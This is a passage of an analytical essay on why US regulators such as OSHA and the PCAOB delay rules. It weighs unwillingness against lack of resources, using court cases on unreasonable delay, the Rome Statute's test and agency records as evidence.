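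OSHA held hearings on its proposed heat protections in June and July 2025, under President Trump, and accepted comments until 30 October. The government's July 2026 agenda lists a revised proposal for December 2026 and final action in October 2027, according to AIHA's *Regulatory Agenda Previews OSHA Actions on Emergency Response, Substance-Specific Standards* (2026). OSHA had apparently not published the revision by early December. In Inside Climate News' *OSHA proposed heat protections for workers* (2026), a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice pointed out that the agenda's dates do not bind the agency.

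The standard is not late compared with OSHA's past standards. The proposal came out 27 months ago, and if OSHA meets its October 2027 date, this stage will have taken about 38 months, almost exactly the average in GAO's audit. Anyone arguing that OSHA is unwilling therefore needs evidence other than the timing.

The Labor Department says OSHA is reviewing comments from the hearings. Heidingsfelder (2026) puts the number of comments at more than 47,000 in *Latest On OSHA's Heat Standard*. Heidingsfelder, a lawyer at a firm that advises businesses, adds that OSHA is weighing industry calls for a reset against a legal limit on how far a final rule can depart from the proposal. A revised proposal would help with that limit, because the public could comment on the changes, but it would also take more time.

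OSHA has meanwhile found staff to work on other rules. It has proposed changes to the respirator provisions of more than a dozen chemical standards and scheduled hearings on them for August 2026. Most of the changes are minor and few employers are likely to oppose them, so this work is a poor comparison, but it does show that the agency can still take proposals through the early stages.

OSHA carried out about 7,000 heat inspections between April 2022 and December 2024, compared with roughly 200 a year before 2021, according to National Law Review's *OSHA's Heat Program to Expire While Heat Standard Stalls* (2026). In April 2026 the Trump administration renewed the inspection programme for five years and added 22 industries, but dropped the numerical target for inspections, according to National Law Review's *OSHA Revives National Emphasis Program for Heat-Related Illness* (2026). OSHA's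 leaders are evidently prepared to act on heat. If they are reluctant, it is to impose binding requirements like those OSHA proposed under Biden.

Many employers object to those requirements. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Federal Heat Safety Rule Still Moving Forward* describes complaints that the proposal was too prescriptive and ignored differences between workplaces, but warns manufacturers against assuming that the rule has stalled. Jordan Barab, OSHA's deputy head from 2009 to 2017, thinks that many companies would accept a weak standard now to prevent a future Democratic administration from writing a strong one. *New Regulatory Agenda Updates OSHA Standards Action* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he still expects no heat standard under this administration, because too many steps remain. An organiser at the Farmworker Association of Florida, quoted by Inside Climate News, fears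 a weaker rule and says that federal agencies "have been gutted". Staff cuts could be slowing the work, but this general complaint does not show how many people OSHA's heat team has lost.

OSHA also faces pressure from the White House and Congress. Some lawyers think the government-wide freeze on new rules in January 2025 halted the heat standard, though OSHA still held hearings on it that summer. In July 2026 a House committee voted along party lines for a bill that would forbid OSHA to finish the rule (Garza, 2026, *Congress may kill the federal heat rule before OSHA can*). The bill's sponsor calls the rule unnecessary and says states can write their own.

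OSHA has most likely been slow because its leaders or the White House do not want the 2024 version of the standard. The planned revision, the industry's objections and the continued inspections all fit that explanation, but the evidence is only moderately strong. It doesn't separate the leaders' wishes from the president's or rule out a staff shortage, and it doesn't show that they would reject a weaker standard.

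Democrats are likely to control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and to increase oversight of OSHA, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *The Future of OSHA and NIOSH in 2027* (2026). Their committees could ask how many people are working on the heat standard, how many worked on it in 2024, and whether a revised draft is already waiting for approval.

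## The American audit regulator under successive boards

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards that accountants must follow when they audit companies listed in the United States. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced most of the board's five members three times since 2017, each time after the SEC got a new chair. The PCAOB's job stayed the same throughout, so its history is close to an incentive test, although its budget also changed.

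Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Until then the profession had written its own auditing standards, through the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In April 2003 the PCAOB adopted all of these as interim standards until it could review them one by one. According to the SEC Historical Society, founding board member Daniel Goelzer described them as "written in disappearing ink". Gary Gensler recalled in the SEC's *Opening Statement on Auditing Standards and Rules* that 42 of the 49 interim standards were still in use when he became SEC chair in 2021. The standard on how auditors should treat a client that might not survive dated from 1989.

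An early defeat may have made the PCAOB cautious. One of the first standards it wrote itself required auditors to examine companies' internal controls. Companies complained that the cost outweighed the benefit, and the PCAOB replaced it with a simpler version after three years. According to the Historical Society, the PCAOB lost much of its post-Enron political support because of the dispute.

### Why fees weaken the plea of poverty

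Listed companies pay most of the PCAOB's costs through an annual fee, and stockbrokers pay most of the rest. For 2025 the companies' share was $346 million and the brokers' share was $29 million, according to the PCAOB's *2025 Budget by Cost Category*. The PCAOB therefore doesn't compete with other agencies for money from Congress. Christina Ho, who joined its board in 2021 and became a critic of its spending, wrote for the Cato Institute that this arrangement gives it "a virtually unlimited budget".

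The SEC must approve both the PCAOB's budget and the fee that funds it, and it starts influencing the budget request months before it approves them. For the 2018 budget, the SEC issued economic assumptions and general guidance before the PCAOB submitted even a preliminary version (SEC, 2018). Compliance Week reported that the PCAOB cut its planned headcount and eliminated vacant posts under pressure from the SEC over costs.

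Congress also determines how the PCAOB uses much of its staff by requiring it to inspect large audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. The only commitment to re-examine the interim standards was the PCAOB's own promise to do so "as soon as possible". In the 2021 budget, the inspections division had 480 posts and the office that writes standards had 29, according to a dissent by board member J. Robert Brown that the PCAOB published.

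Even so, a lack of money does not explain two decades of slow progress well. The standards office's 2025 budget was $12.6 million, about 3 per cent of the PCAOB's total budget. In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, Christina Ho says the PCAOB had underspent its budget by an average of more than 7 per cent a year since 2018. The unspent money was more than twice what the standards office cost, so leaders who wanted to double the office could probably have afforded it.

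The PCAOB may have been unable to hire the people it needed. In 2014 it spent about 10 per cent less than it had budgeted, judging by figures in Tysiac (2015), *PCAOB attempting to make standard setting more efficient*. Its chairman, James Doty, attributed the smaller 2015 budget partly to competition for experienced professionals.

### Three boards and what they finished

Doty's board served for seven years, until the SEC replaced it at the end of 2017. By Brown's count, it published five consultation papers, issued 16 proposals or further requests for comment, and finished seven new or amended standards. In December 2014 the SEC's chief accountant, James Schnurr, told reporters that important projects were moving too slowly and that the process might be at fault. He added that the PCAOB's international counterpart had already dealt with most of the same subjects, according to the Journal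 of Accountancy's *SEC official* (2014). SEC officials had been publicly urging the PCAOB to move faster for several years, so the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, was probably not the obstacle.

Doty agreed that the process could be improved, and the 2015 budget paid for a review of it. The standard on what auditors must say in their reports took more than six years from consultation to approval. The PCAOB consulted on it in June 2011, proposed it in August 2013 and planned to propose a revised version by March 2015. The SEC approved the final text in October 2017.

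Disagreements on the board may also have slowed the work. Kalorama Legal Services' *Report on the Corporate Governance of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2021), which the SEC commissioned, found that tensions among members seemed to be growing by 2012 and had made collaboration much harder. Kalorama also repeats complaints that the PCAOB had failed to act on major standards, but says it did not check them.

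The next board, under William Duhnke, took office in early 2018. It finished two standards that Doty's board had largely written, and published a consultation on quality control, the systems an audit firm uses to check its own work. In September 2020 it dropped three projects from its agenda, which covered auditors' duties when a client breaks the law, when a client may fail, and when a client publishes performance figures outside its audited accounts. In a second dissent on the PCAOB's website, Brown objected that investors had repeatedly asked for this work and that the board had not adequately explained its decision. The PCAOB's two advisory groups had not met in public since November 2018.

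Duhnke's board might have lacked experienced staff, because seven senior officials left in 2018 and some of their posts stayed vacant for more than a year. But the board itself decided on those departures, apart from voluntary retirements, and Kalorama found no evidence that the vacancies incapacitated the PCAOB. Critics accused Duhnke of being too friendly to accounting firms, according to Mondaq's *SEC Removes Duhnke as PCAOB Chair*. The dropped projects are consistent with that accusation, but Carpenter and Moss would require much stronger evidence before calling a regulator captured.

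In June 2021 the SEC dismissed Duhnke and invited applications for all the board seats (Maine, 2021, *Reconstituted PCAOB approves new budget*). Erica Williams became chair in January 2022. By July, staff were working on more than 25 standards in eight projects (Bramwell, 2022, *PCAOB ‘Up to the Task’ of Updating Standards, Tougher Enforcement*). One eventual result was a standard on confirmation, the practice of checking a client's figures with its bank or customers. When the PCAOB (2023) announced the standard's adoption, it acknowledged that the work had been stalled since 2010.

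The largest batch of new standards and rules came in 2024. The PCAOB (2024) lists a new quality-control standard (QC 1000), a standard on auditors' general responsibilities, amendments on computer-assisted analysis, and a rule on individuals who negligently contribute to their firm's violations. In November the board adopted two more rules, which required firms to disclose more about their audits, finances and management.

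The table compares each year's output with the budget and the number of posts it funded, using figures from the PCAOB and later reports. The counts exclude rules that only implemented a new law or copied an SEC change.

| Year | Budget ($ million) | Posts | Proposed | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 273.7 | 838 | 0 | 0 |
| 2020 | 284.7 | 850 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 287.3 | 859 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 310.3 | 891 | 2 | 1 |
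| 2023 | 349.5 | 926 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 384.7 | 946 | 4 | at least 6 (2 later withdrawn) |
| 2025 | 399.7 | 945 | 0 | 0 |

Williams's board looks very productive compared with the three years before it, but the contrast with Doty's board is smaller. Leaving out rules on discipline and registration, Williams's board made eight proposals in three and a half years, or 2.3 a year. Doty's board issued 16 proposals and further requests for comment in seven years, which is the same rate. Williams's board adopted two standards a year and Doty's one, but Williams's rate falls to 1.4 without the two standards that the PCAOB later withdrew. Her board moved faster mainly because it usually asked for comments once and then adopted the text, whereas Doty's often asked for another round.

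### Did output rise before the money?

Christina Ho has said that the PCAOB's budget grew by about 40 per cent between 2022 and 2025, but the budgets in the table show growth of 29 per cent. The journalist Soyoung Ho (2024) reported in *PCAOB Approves 2025 Budget* that Christina Ho had earlier measured the 40 per cent from the 2020 budget. On either figure, the PCAOB got new leaders and much more money at about the same time, so it isn't possible to tell from the burst of adoptions in 2024 which of the two changes mattered.

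Output began to rise before the large budget increases, which helps a little in telling unwillingness from inability. The board itself did not approve the first large increase, 12.6 per cent for 2023, until 18 November 2022, according to Going Concern's *The PCAOB Thinks It Deserves a 12.6% Raise*. By then Williams's board had rewritten the agenda, put staff to work on dozens of old standards and adopted one new one. It also proposed QC 1000 that month.

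Some of the new money arrived before output rose. The 2022 budget was already 8 per cent larger than the previous one and included extra posts for the standards office. Duane DesParte, the acting chair before Williams, said in a PCAOB statement that these posts would give the office more capacity to advance its projects. The earliest results also owed a lot to previous boards. The 2022 standard on audits shared by several firms came from a project that predated Duhnke's board. QC 1000 followed the 2019 consultation, and the confirmation proposal revised the one from 2010. A new board that quickly finishes half-written standards has not shown that it could have written new ones with the same staff.

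In 2025 the PCAOB budgeted about $317,000 in personnel costs per post, so the standards office's $12.6 million would have paid for roughly 40 people, compared with 29 in 2021. By the delay formula used earlier, 38 per cent more staff would shorten each project by a little over a quarter. That cannot explain how the PCAOB went from no proposals in three years to six in the next two. This rough estimate leaves out the PCAOB's economists and lawyers, who also work on standards and whose offices grew too, but their help would have to be implausibly large to explain the rest of the increase.

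The change of leaders therefore probably explains most of the difference between Duhnke's board and Williams's. Comparing the two boards does not separate the board's wishes from the SEC's, because Gensler wanted the old standards replaced and the SEC chose members who would replace them.

Williams's board was willing to act and had more money, but it still left some work unfinished. In 2023 it proposed a standard on auditors' duties when a client breaks the law, one of the subjects Duhnke's board had dropped, and expected to adopt it in 2024. The board never adopted the standard, and the PCAOB's *Rulemaking Docket* still lists it as a proposal whose comment period has closed. When the board proposed it, DesParte, by then an ordinary member, warned that the agenda as a whole could greatly expand the scope and cost of audits. Strong opposition may explain why this standard stalled while less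 disputed ones were adopted.

### Whether the slow boards were careful and the fast one hasty

Business groups dispute that a faster board is a better one. In *PCAOB Regulatory Process* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce accused Williams's board of cutting corners. Her board usually allowed 60 days for comments on a proposed standard, while at least 90 had normally been allowed before. It asked for comments again on only one project, confirmation, while earlier boards had done so on eight. The Chamber also thought that the board's estimates of costs and benefits were weak and that its effective dates gave firms too little time.

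The Chamber represents companies that pay for audits, so it had reasons to want fewer requirements. But its description of the process fits the record, because Williams's board saved time mainly by skipping extra rounds of comment. Shorter comment periods mattered less, since each saved about a month, whereas the second proposal on auditors' reports was planned for 19 months after the first.

Hester Peirce, a Republican SEC commissioner, made a broader argument for going slowly in *Twenty Years, Forty %?* (2023). Firms have to retrain staff and rewrite procedures for every new standard, and she argued that several at once could distract them from audits, which might cause widespread deficiencies when the standards took effect. She also asked how the PCAOB avoided spending years on old standards that had been working well. If some of the 42 interim standards still worked well, Gensler's count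 is weaker evidence of neglect than it appears.

In the SEC's *Three from the PCAOB* (2024), Peirce complained that the PCAOB was "rushing new standards out the door". She still supported two of the three items before her that day, the standard on general responsibilities and the amendments on computer-assisted analysis, so she evidently did not think the pace had ruined those two.

Investor groups had asked for faster work long before Williams arrived. In 2018 the trade union federation AFL-CIO, whose members' pensions depend on company accounts, urged the PCAOB to keep its standards moving. The PCAOB's own investor advisers wanted work on clients' lawbreaking to proceed "with some degree of speed". Gensler pointed out that the AICPA had updated many of its standards for auditing private companies, while auditors of listed companies still used the old versions. The AICPA's progress suggests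 that the technical work was feasible, though a profession can agree on its own rules more easily than a regulator can impose them.

Inspection results do not yet settle the argument. Peirce noted that 46 per cent of the audits that PCAOB staff reviewed in 2023 had at least one serious deficiency. Most of Williams's standards were not yet in force, so those standards cannot have caused the deficiencies. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26 per cent in 2023 to 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) questions whether audits improved so much in one year and suggests that the PCAOB or the SEC may have become more lenient, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

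Caution seems to explain the earlier slowness better under Doty's board than under Duhnke's. A careful regulator should leave evidence of its care, such as consultations, studies and revised drafts. Doty's board left plenty, and it seems to have wanted to issue standards but found it hard to stop consulting. Duhnke's board dropped projects and let its advisory groups stop meeting, so its slowness looks more like unwillingness, even if its members believed that writing fewer standards was right.

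### The halt of 2025

The PCAOB had the largest budget in its history in 2025. In November 2024 it had said that in 2025 the board would consider adopting a standard on analytical procedures and proposing a new one on clients that might fail, but neither happened. It withdrew the two rules on firms' disclosures within three months of adopting them, and according to Christina Ho it gave no explanation. By December 2025 its only other formal action on standards or rules had been to postpone QC 1000.

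A lack of money does not explain this halt, which began before the chair changed. Williams was in charge until July 2025, when she resigned at the request of the new SEC chair, Paul Atkins, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. For the first half of the year the PCAOB therefore had the same chair and more money than before, but it produced nothing. The main change was in its oversight. A new president had taken office in January, and the SEC, which must approve every PCAOB standard, had new leadership. The House of Representatives also passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, although the Senate removed that provision.

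The board most likely stopped because it expected the SEC to reject its work, or because the SEC told it to stop. Fear that the board would be abolished may also have distracted the staff or encouraged some to leave. But a general shortage of staff is an unlikely cause, because the PCAOB ended the year with 864 people, which is fewer than the 945 posts it had budgeted for but more than the 859 in its 2021 budget.

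The postponement of QC 1000 is harder to classify. On 28 August 2025 the PCAOB postponed the standard's effective date by a year, to 15 December 2026, but left the text unchanged. It said that some firms had met practical difficulties they might not be able to overcome by the original date, and that one more year would be enough. Dunshee (2025), in *Audits*, cites a Reuters report that Atkins had been pressing for a delay after hearing from audit firms. The firms' difficulties may have been real, and they support the Chamber's complaint about effective dates. But the PCAOB announced the delay only after Atkins, its superior, had asked for one, so it is hard to tell whether the board would have granted the extra year on its own.

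By February 2026 the SEC had installed Demetrios Logothetis as the PCAOB's new chair, and George Botic was the only member left from the previous board. The PCAOB's 2026 budget was $362.1 million, 9.4 per cent less than in 2025. Because it had not spent its full 2025 budget, the cut in actual spending was only 3.7 per cent, according to the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*. The PCAOB planned to reduce its staff to 817 by the end of 2026, and in May the Financial Times reported that it was considering deeper cuts. These reductions could slow any future work on standards, but they did not cause the halt, which began almost a year before the 2026 budget took effect.

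## Court cases, official explanations and published timetables

When someone sues a US agency over a late rule, the agency has to explain the delay, and its opponents can dispute the explanation. The PCAOB never had to explain to a judge why it stopped issuing standards in 2025.

Judges hear these cases under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which requires them to compel action that an agency has "unreasonably delayed". They first decide whether the law obliges the agency to act. If it does, and the delay is unreasonable, they can set a deadline, but they can't dictate the rule's contents.

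### The six TRAC factors

Most federal appeals courts judge agency delay by six factors from the D.C. Circuit's *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), usually called TRAC. In that case, several non-profit groups wanted the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to decide whether the telephone company AT&T owed its customers refunds for alleged overcharges.

| Factor | What it concerns |
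|---|---|
| A "rule of reason" should govern how long an agency takes | Overall reasonableness |
| Congress may have set a timetable or shown how fast it expected action | What the law expects |
| Delay is less tolerable when health and welfare are at stake than in economic regulation | Harm |
| Speeding up this action may hold back work of higher or competing priority | Resources and priorities |
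| Delay damages people's interests to a greater or lesser extent | Harm |
| The court need not find any impropriety behind the delay | Motive |

When judges decide whether an agency's delay is unreasonable, they take its lack of resources into account mainly by considering its competing priorities. They may count bad faith against the agency, but they can also rule against one whose leaders were honest and overstretched, so a finding of unreasonable delay does not establish that the agency was unwilling to act.

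In TRAC, the FCC had taken five years, but the judges did not order it to decide. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Agencies and Claims of Unreasonable Delay* (2013), they relied on the FCC's assurance that it was working quickly and on the fact that only money was at stake. They made the FCC name a completion date and kept the case open to make sure it complied.

*Agency Delay and the Courts* (Gavoor and Platt, 2025) explains that the Fourth and Tenth Circuits do not weigh these factors where Congress has set a deadline. In those cases, judges must order the agency to act, so a shortage of staff is no defence. Elsewhere the results are hard to predict. The paper cites a report that found courts had condemned delays as short as five months and accepted others as long as ten years.

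### Hexavalent chromium

Workers inhale hexavalent chromium, which causes lung cancer, during chrome plating and stainless steel welding. OSHA's exposure limit dated from 1971 and was based on a 1943 recommendation that did not consider cancer. In 1993 the campaign group Public Citizen asked for an emergency standard. OSHA refused, but it agreed that the existing limit was inadequate and expected to propose a new one by March 1995. Later, a study that OSHA had commissioned estimated that a working lifetime at the old limit would cause 88 to 342 extra cancer deaths per thousand workers.

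Public Citizen sued in 1997 and lost, partly because OSHA said it would publish a proposal by September 1999. OSHA missed that date, and Public Citizen sued again. In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Chao* (2002), the Third Circuit noted that OSHA had missed all ten of its target dates, and examined each of the agency's explanations.

OSHA said budget cuts, government shutdowns and new duties towards small businesses had limited its resources in the 1990s. It had finished other rules in the meantime, including one on another carcinogen, and had devoted most of its rule-writing resources in 1999 and 2000 to ergonomics. In January 2001 the Bush administration required a newly appointed agency head to approve any new rule, and OSHA had no such head until August. The attacks of September 11 and the anthrax letters then diverted its staff to protecting rescue and clean-up workers. OSHA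 also argued that the science was unsettled and that it would be hard to show that so many industries could comply.

The judges accepted that OSHA's competing priorities were significant. However, they held that those priorities could explain slow progress but not indefinite delay. GAO's later figures for the ergonomics team support OSHA's claim about competing priorities.

OSHA's scientific explanation was less convincing. It had been waiting for a Johns Hopkins study that would take account of smoking. The study appeared in August 2000 and found that exposed workers were 2.24 times as likely as other people to die of lung cancer. Three months later OSHA postponed its proposal again, and in December 2001 it reclassified the rule as a "long-term action" with no date. It told the court that it had not finished evaluating the study and that nobody knew whether all chromium compounds were equally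 dangerous. But it did not claim to have investigated that question since it arose in the first lawsuit.

OSHA's staff had visited more than 20 worksites and hired outside experts, but the proposal was delayed further even after OSHA had the main fact it was waiting for. OSHA also finished its ergonomics standard in November 2000, which should have freed many people, yet the chromium work did not benefit. New leaders and the September 11 attacks make this a poor test of whether resources were the problem, but a shortage of rule-writers was probably not the only obstacle.

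At the hearing on 5 November 2002, OSHA's lawyer admitted that a rule might take another 10 or 20 years. On 4 December OSHA announced that it had begun the rulemaking. It seemed to the judges that OSHA had done so because of the displeasure they had shown. On 24 December they still ruled the delay unreasonable, and gave the two sides 60 days to agree a timetable through mediation.

The court then set a deadline of 4 October 2004 for the proposal, and OSHA published it that day. The proposal would have cut the limit from 52 micrograms per cubic metre to one, according to the Third Circuit's *Public Citizen Health Research v. US Dept of Labor*. OSHA issued the final standard, with a limit of five, in February 2006, 17 months after the proposal. The average time between those two steps in GAO's audit was 39 months.

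### Lead dust

In 2009 campaigners asked the EPA to lower its 2001 limits for lead dust on floors and window sills, because researchers had found lead more dangerous to children than the EPA had assumed. The EPA granted the request that October, without promising a date or an outcome. The Ninth Circuit's *In re A Community Voice* (2017) describes what the EPA did next. Its scientific advisers approved a method in 2010, and the following year its staff confirmed that laboratories could detect lower levels. The EPA and the housing department then developed a survey to find out whether lower limits were practical. The survey was ready in June 2012 but was not authorised until May 2014. The results, in October 2015, showed that lower limits were feasible. The judges saw no sign of any work after that.

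The campaigners went to court in August 2016. The EPA replied that it was working diligently and had promised only to begin a proceeding. It estimated that it might publish a proposal in 2021 and a final rule in 2023, and warned that a much faster timetable would prevent proper deliberation.

Two of the three judges were willing to assume that the EPA had many competing priorities and had acted in good faith. They still ruled against it because children were at risk, eight years had passed and the EPA offered no firm timetable. They ordered the EPA to propose a rule within 90 days of their decision becoming final and to issue the final rule a year after that. The third judge dissented, arguing that no law required the EPA to write the rule.

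Yeatman objects in *9th Circuit Split Decision Supercharges APA §§ 553(e), 555(b)* that the EPA had spent those years investigating whether it needed a new rule. The dates support him up to October 2015, though they also show that the EPA waited almost two years for permission to run the survey. The White House has to approve most federal surveys of the public, so that wait may have been outside the EPA's control. His argument is weaker for the period after the survey results came in, when the EPA still expected to need until 2021 to publish a proposal.

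The EPA issued its proposal in June 2018 and its final rule in June 2019, about four years ahead of its own estimate. But in *A Community Voice v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2021), the Ninth Circuit upheld a challenge to the rule and found that the EPA's standards still did not identify all the levels of lead that harm health.

### What compliance without new money shows

Judges can give an agency a deadline but not money or staff. OSHA and the EPA both met their deadlines, so their leaders evidently could have assigned people with the right expertise to these two rules sooner. Those people may have been needed for other work, though.

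An agency may meet a deadline by neglecting something else. The Congressional Research Service describes a case study of "hammer" provisions, which impose a penalty if an agency misses a congressional deadline. The agency in the study acted quickly, but it neglected other duties, left decisions to lower-level staff and arguably had too little time for some of the science.

When a court forces a body to speed up one rule, the body may also just change the order of its work. Suppose it has 40 staff and ten rules that need 240 person-months each. If it spreads its staff evenly, all ten rules take 60 months. If a court makes it put 20 people on one rule, that rule takes 12 months. The other nine still finish in month 60, because the total work is the same. The body has sped up one rule without having spare staff or dropping any other rule. This works only if people can move between rules and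 none of the other nine was about to finish.

To tell these possibilities apart, an observer would need to know where the extra people came from and which other rules were delayed after the order. The observer would also need to know how good the result was, since an agency can save time by attempting less.

A court order to act is not evidence that the judges thought the agency had enough money. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to resume work on a licence for a nuclear waste site, although even the challengers admitted that the commission's funding was inadequate, as Gavoor and Platt point out.

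The chromium and lead cases are also atypical. Gavoor and Platt found 103 published appeals court opinions on APA delay claims between 1992 and 2022, and the plaintiffs usually lost. Their count leaves out settlements and cases that ended because the agency acted, so it understates how often lawsuits get results. Still, the plaintiffs' record suggests that the agencies that lose on appeal are among the slowest and unrepresentative of the rest.

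### Who should have to prove the reason

The agency holds most of the evidence about why it is slow, so a legal challenge can depend heavily on which side has to produce that evidence. Sant’Ambrogio (2011), in *Agency Delays*, proposes shifting this burden as the work advances. If an agency has put off a rule as a low priority, the challenger would have to prove that the costs of delay clearly outweigh the benefits. The agency could point to its other work in reply, but only if that work serves the same statutory goals.

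Under Sant'Ambrogio's proposal, an agency would have to justify its delay once it had begun substantive work on a rule or called the rule a priority. Courts would presume a delay of more than two years to be unreasonable unless the agency could show that the extra time would improve the rule enough to outweigh the harm of waiting. Sant'Ambrogio reasons that an agency that has called a rule important is less believable when it blames the delay on other priorities. Opponents also have more reason to derail a rule once they can see what it will require.

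He illustrates the harm of waiting with a safety rule that would prevent 95 injuries a year if the agency issued it now, or 98 a year if the agency took another year. The later rule would prevent only three more injuries annually, so it would take almost 32 years to make up for the 95 that the agency failed to prevent by waiting.

Under this proposal, OSHA would have had to defend its chromium delay from the mid-1990s. But OSHA's standards take nearly eight years on average, so the presumption would apply to most of them, including those its leaders badly wanted. It would be better at getting agencies to produce evidence than at distinguishing unwilling agencies from overloaded ones. Sant'Ambrogio concedes that agencies might also respond by giving fewer rules priority status.

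Gavoor and Platt blame part of the unpredictability on confusion between two legal remedies. *Mandamus* is a centuries-old court order that requires an official to perform a clear duty. It is meant to be rare, and judges may refuse it even when the official is at fault. Under the APA, by contrast, courts "shall compel" unreasonably delayed action. TRAC was a mandamus case, but many courts now apply its factors to APA claims, and they disagree about whether they must order action once they find a delay unreasonable.

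They also complain that the TRAC factors look backwards and give too little weight to conditions inside the agency. They want agencies to answer claims with evidence about their operations, staffing and priorities, and suggest that judges might ask how much longer the work will take. That would help courts identify the cause of a delay. They also suggest that courts defer more to agencies that allocate staff according to the president's priorities, which would make it easier for a president to stall a rule by assigning too few people to it.

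In *Asghari v. Rubio*, a brief for the Cato Institute in a visa case, Ellsworth, Spaeth and colleagues (2025) object to judges comparing a delay with the agency's usual processing time. They argue that this makes any typical delay count as reasonable and gives an agency more deference as its backlog grows. They also want judges to collect evidence before applying the TRAC factors, because a plaintiff's complaint cannot show what other work the agency had.

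### Unwillingness and inability in the Rome Statute

The International Criminal Court has rules for telling unwillingness from inability. Under Article 17 of its founding treaty, the 1998 Rome Statute, the court must leave a case to a country that is investigating or prosecuting it, unless that country is "unwilling or unable genuinely" to do so.

Article 17 lists three signs of unwillingness: the country is using the proceedings to shield the suspect, the proceedings are unjustifiably delayed, or they lack independence or impartiality. The second and third count only if they are inconsistent with an intent to bring the suspect to justice. To determine inability, the judges consider whether the national judicial system has wholly or substantially collapsed or is unavailable, so that the country cannot obtain the suspect or the evidence, or otherwise carry out the proceedings.

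Delay therefore counts towards unwillingness only if it is unjustified and hard to reconcile with a real intention to prosecute. By this test, the length of the delay to the chromium rule would not be enough to show unwillingness, but OSHA's decision to shelve the rule after the Johns Hopkins study appeared would count towards it. The standard for inability is too strict for regulators, because an agency with five people working on a rule may be badly understaffed without having collapsed. But the standard is useful in requiring somebody to identify the failure preventing the work.

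A country can also be able to try one suspect but not another. In 2013 the court's judges found Libya unable to try Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, whom a militia was holding outside the government's control. A few months later they found it willing and able to try Abdullah al-Senussi, who was in the government's custody.

The court may take over the case whether it finds unwillingness or inability, so it can tolerate some imprecision about which applies. A legislature needs a more precise answer to choose between providing more money and setting a deadline.

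### What officials say about their own delay

Officials usually know better than anyone else why their agency is slow, but they have reasons to blame a lack of money or staff. That explanation attracts sympathy and perhaps a larger budget. Admitting reluctance could help the other side in a lawsuit, and an appointee who blames the White House may lose the job.

Insiders can give journalists explanations for delay that an agency is unlikely to offer in court. Sant'Ambrogio cites a 2008 Washington Post report in which OSHA officials said that political appointees had withdrawn some workplace health rules and "slow-rolled" others under pressure from industry. These officials may have had grievances, and their account does not show that anyone slow-rolled the chromium rule.

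Official explanations are most useful when they name a specific obstacle, because work should resume once the obstacle is gone. OSHA said it was waiting for the Johns Hopkins study, but it did not resume work when the study was finished. Admissions that hurt the speaker's own case deserve more weight than statements that help it. OSHA's lawyer had nothing to gain by conceding that the rule might take another 20 years, whereas the EPA had an incentive to overestimate to the court how long it needed.

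### Published timetables

The Unified Agenda of planned rules looks like a more neutral source. The Third Circuit opinion records what OSHA's agendas promised for chromium:

| Agenda | Date given for the proposal | Months away |
|---|---|---|
| November 1995 | July 1996 | 8 |
| May 1996 | June 1997 | 13 |
| November 1996 | September 1997 | 10 |
| April 1997 | September 1998 | 17 |
| November 1999 | June 2001 | 19 |
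| November 2000 | September 2001 | 10 |
| December 2001 | To be determined | – |

In November 2000, the proposal was scheduled slightly further in the future than it had been five years earlier, though steady progress by staff should have shortened the time remaining. This is good evidence that the dates were not realistic forecasts, but it doesn't show why. OSHA could have kept moving people to other work, or it could have listed dates it never meant to keep. OSHA argued that listing a rule did not oblige it to act.

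Agencies also choose when to list a rule. In *Strategic Rulemaking Disclosure* (2016), Jennifer Nou and Edward Stiglitz compared the Unified Agenda with three decades of proposals in the Federal Register. About 70 per cent of the proposals had not appeared in the agenda before publication. Changed plans and unexpected events could explain many of these omissions, but the pattern suggested that agencies were also disclosing rules strategically with regard to Congress, though not the president.

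A rule's absence from the agenda is therefore poor evidence that nobody is working on it. Some studies, including GAO's audit of OSHA, date some rules from their first listing, so late listing can also make an agency look faster than it is.

### Records that are harder to shape

People inside an agency create some records for routine purposes, often before anyone has complained about a delay. These are harder to tailor to a later dispute:

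- Time sheets show how many hours staff spent on a rule, provided that the agency gives each rule its own code.
- Dated drafts show when staff finished their part.
- Clearance logs show how long each office held the draft. OIRA publishes the dates on which it receives and releases a rule.
- Contracts for studies show whether anyone was collecting the facts that the agency said it was waiting for.
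- Internal messages can reveal motives, which hours and dates cannot, although officials who expect disclosure may use the telephone.

Outsiders may struggle to obtain agency records. Sant’Ambrogio warns that government lawyers often claim executive privileges, which can hide improper influence from a court, and he urges judges to examine such claims closely. Gavoor and Platt say TRAC gives no guidance on what record an agency should compile in a delay case. They think a clearer test would help plaintiffs decide what to request under the Freedom of Information Act before they sue.

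An agency may withhold the text of a draft rule, but if the requester sues, it usually has to describe the documents it is withholding, including their dates. Those dates may be enough to show who had the rule when it stalled.

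## Delay imposed by those who control the body

*Imposed incapacity* is a shortage of staff, money, members or permission that someone with authority over a body created or chose not to fix. Body B in the earlier example needs 60 months for its rule because it has only four employees. If it once had 20 and a president stopped it from replacing those who left, B is still unable, and the resource test will correctly show that more staff would help. But more money from the legislature won't help if the president can stop B from spending it.

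The definition covers neglect as well as hostility. Outsiders can usually find out who could have fixed a shortage long before they can find out why that person didn't.

### Weakening an agency instead of repealing its rules

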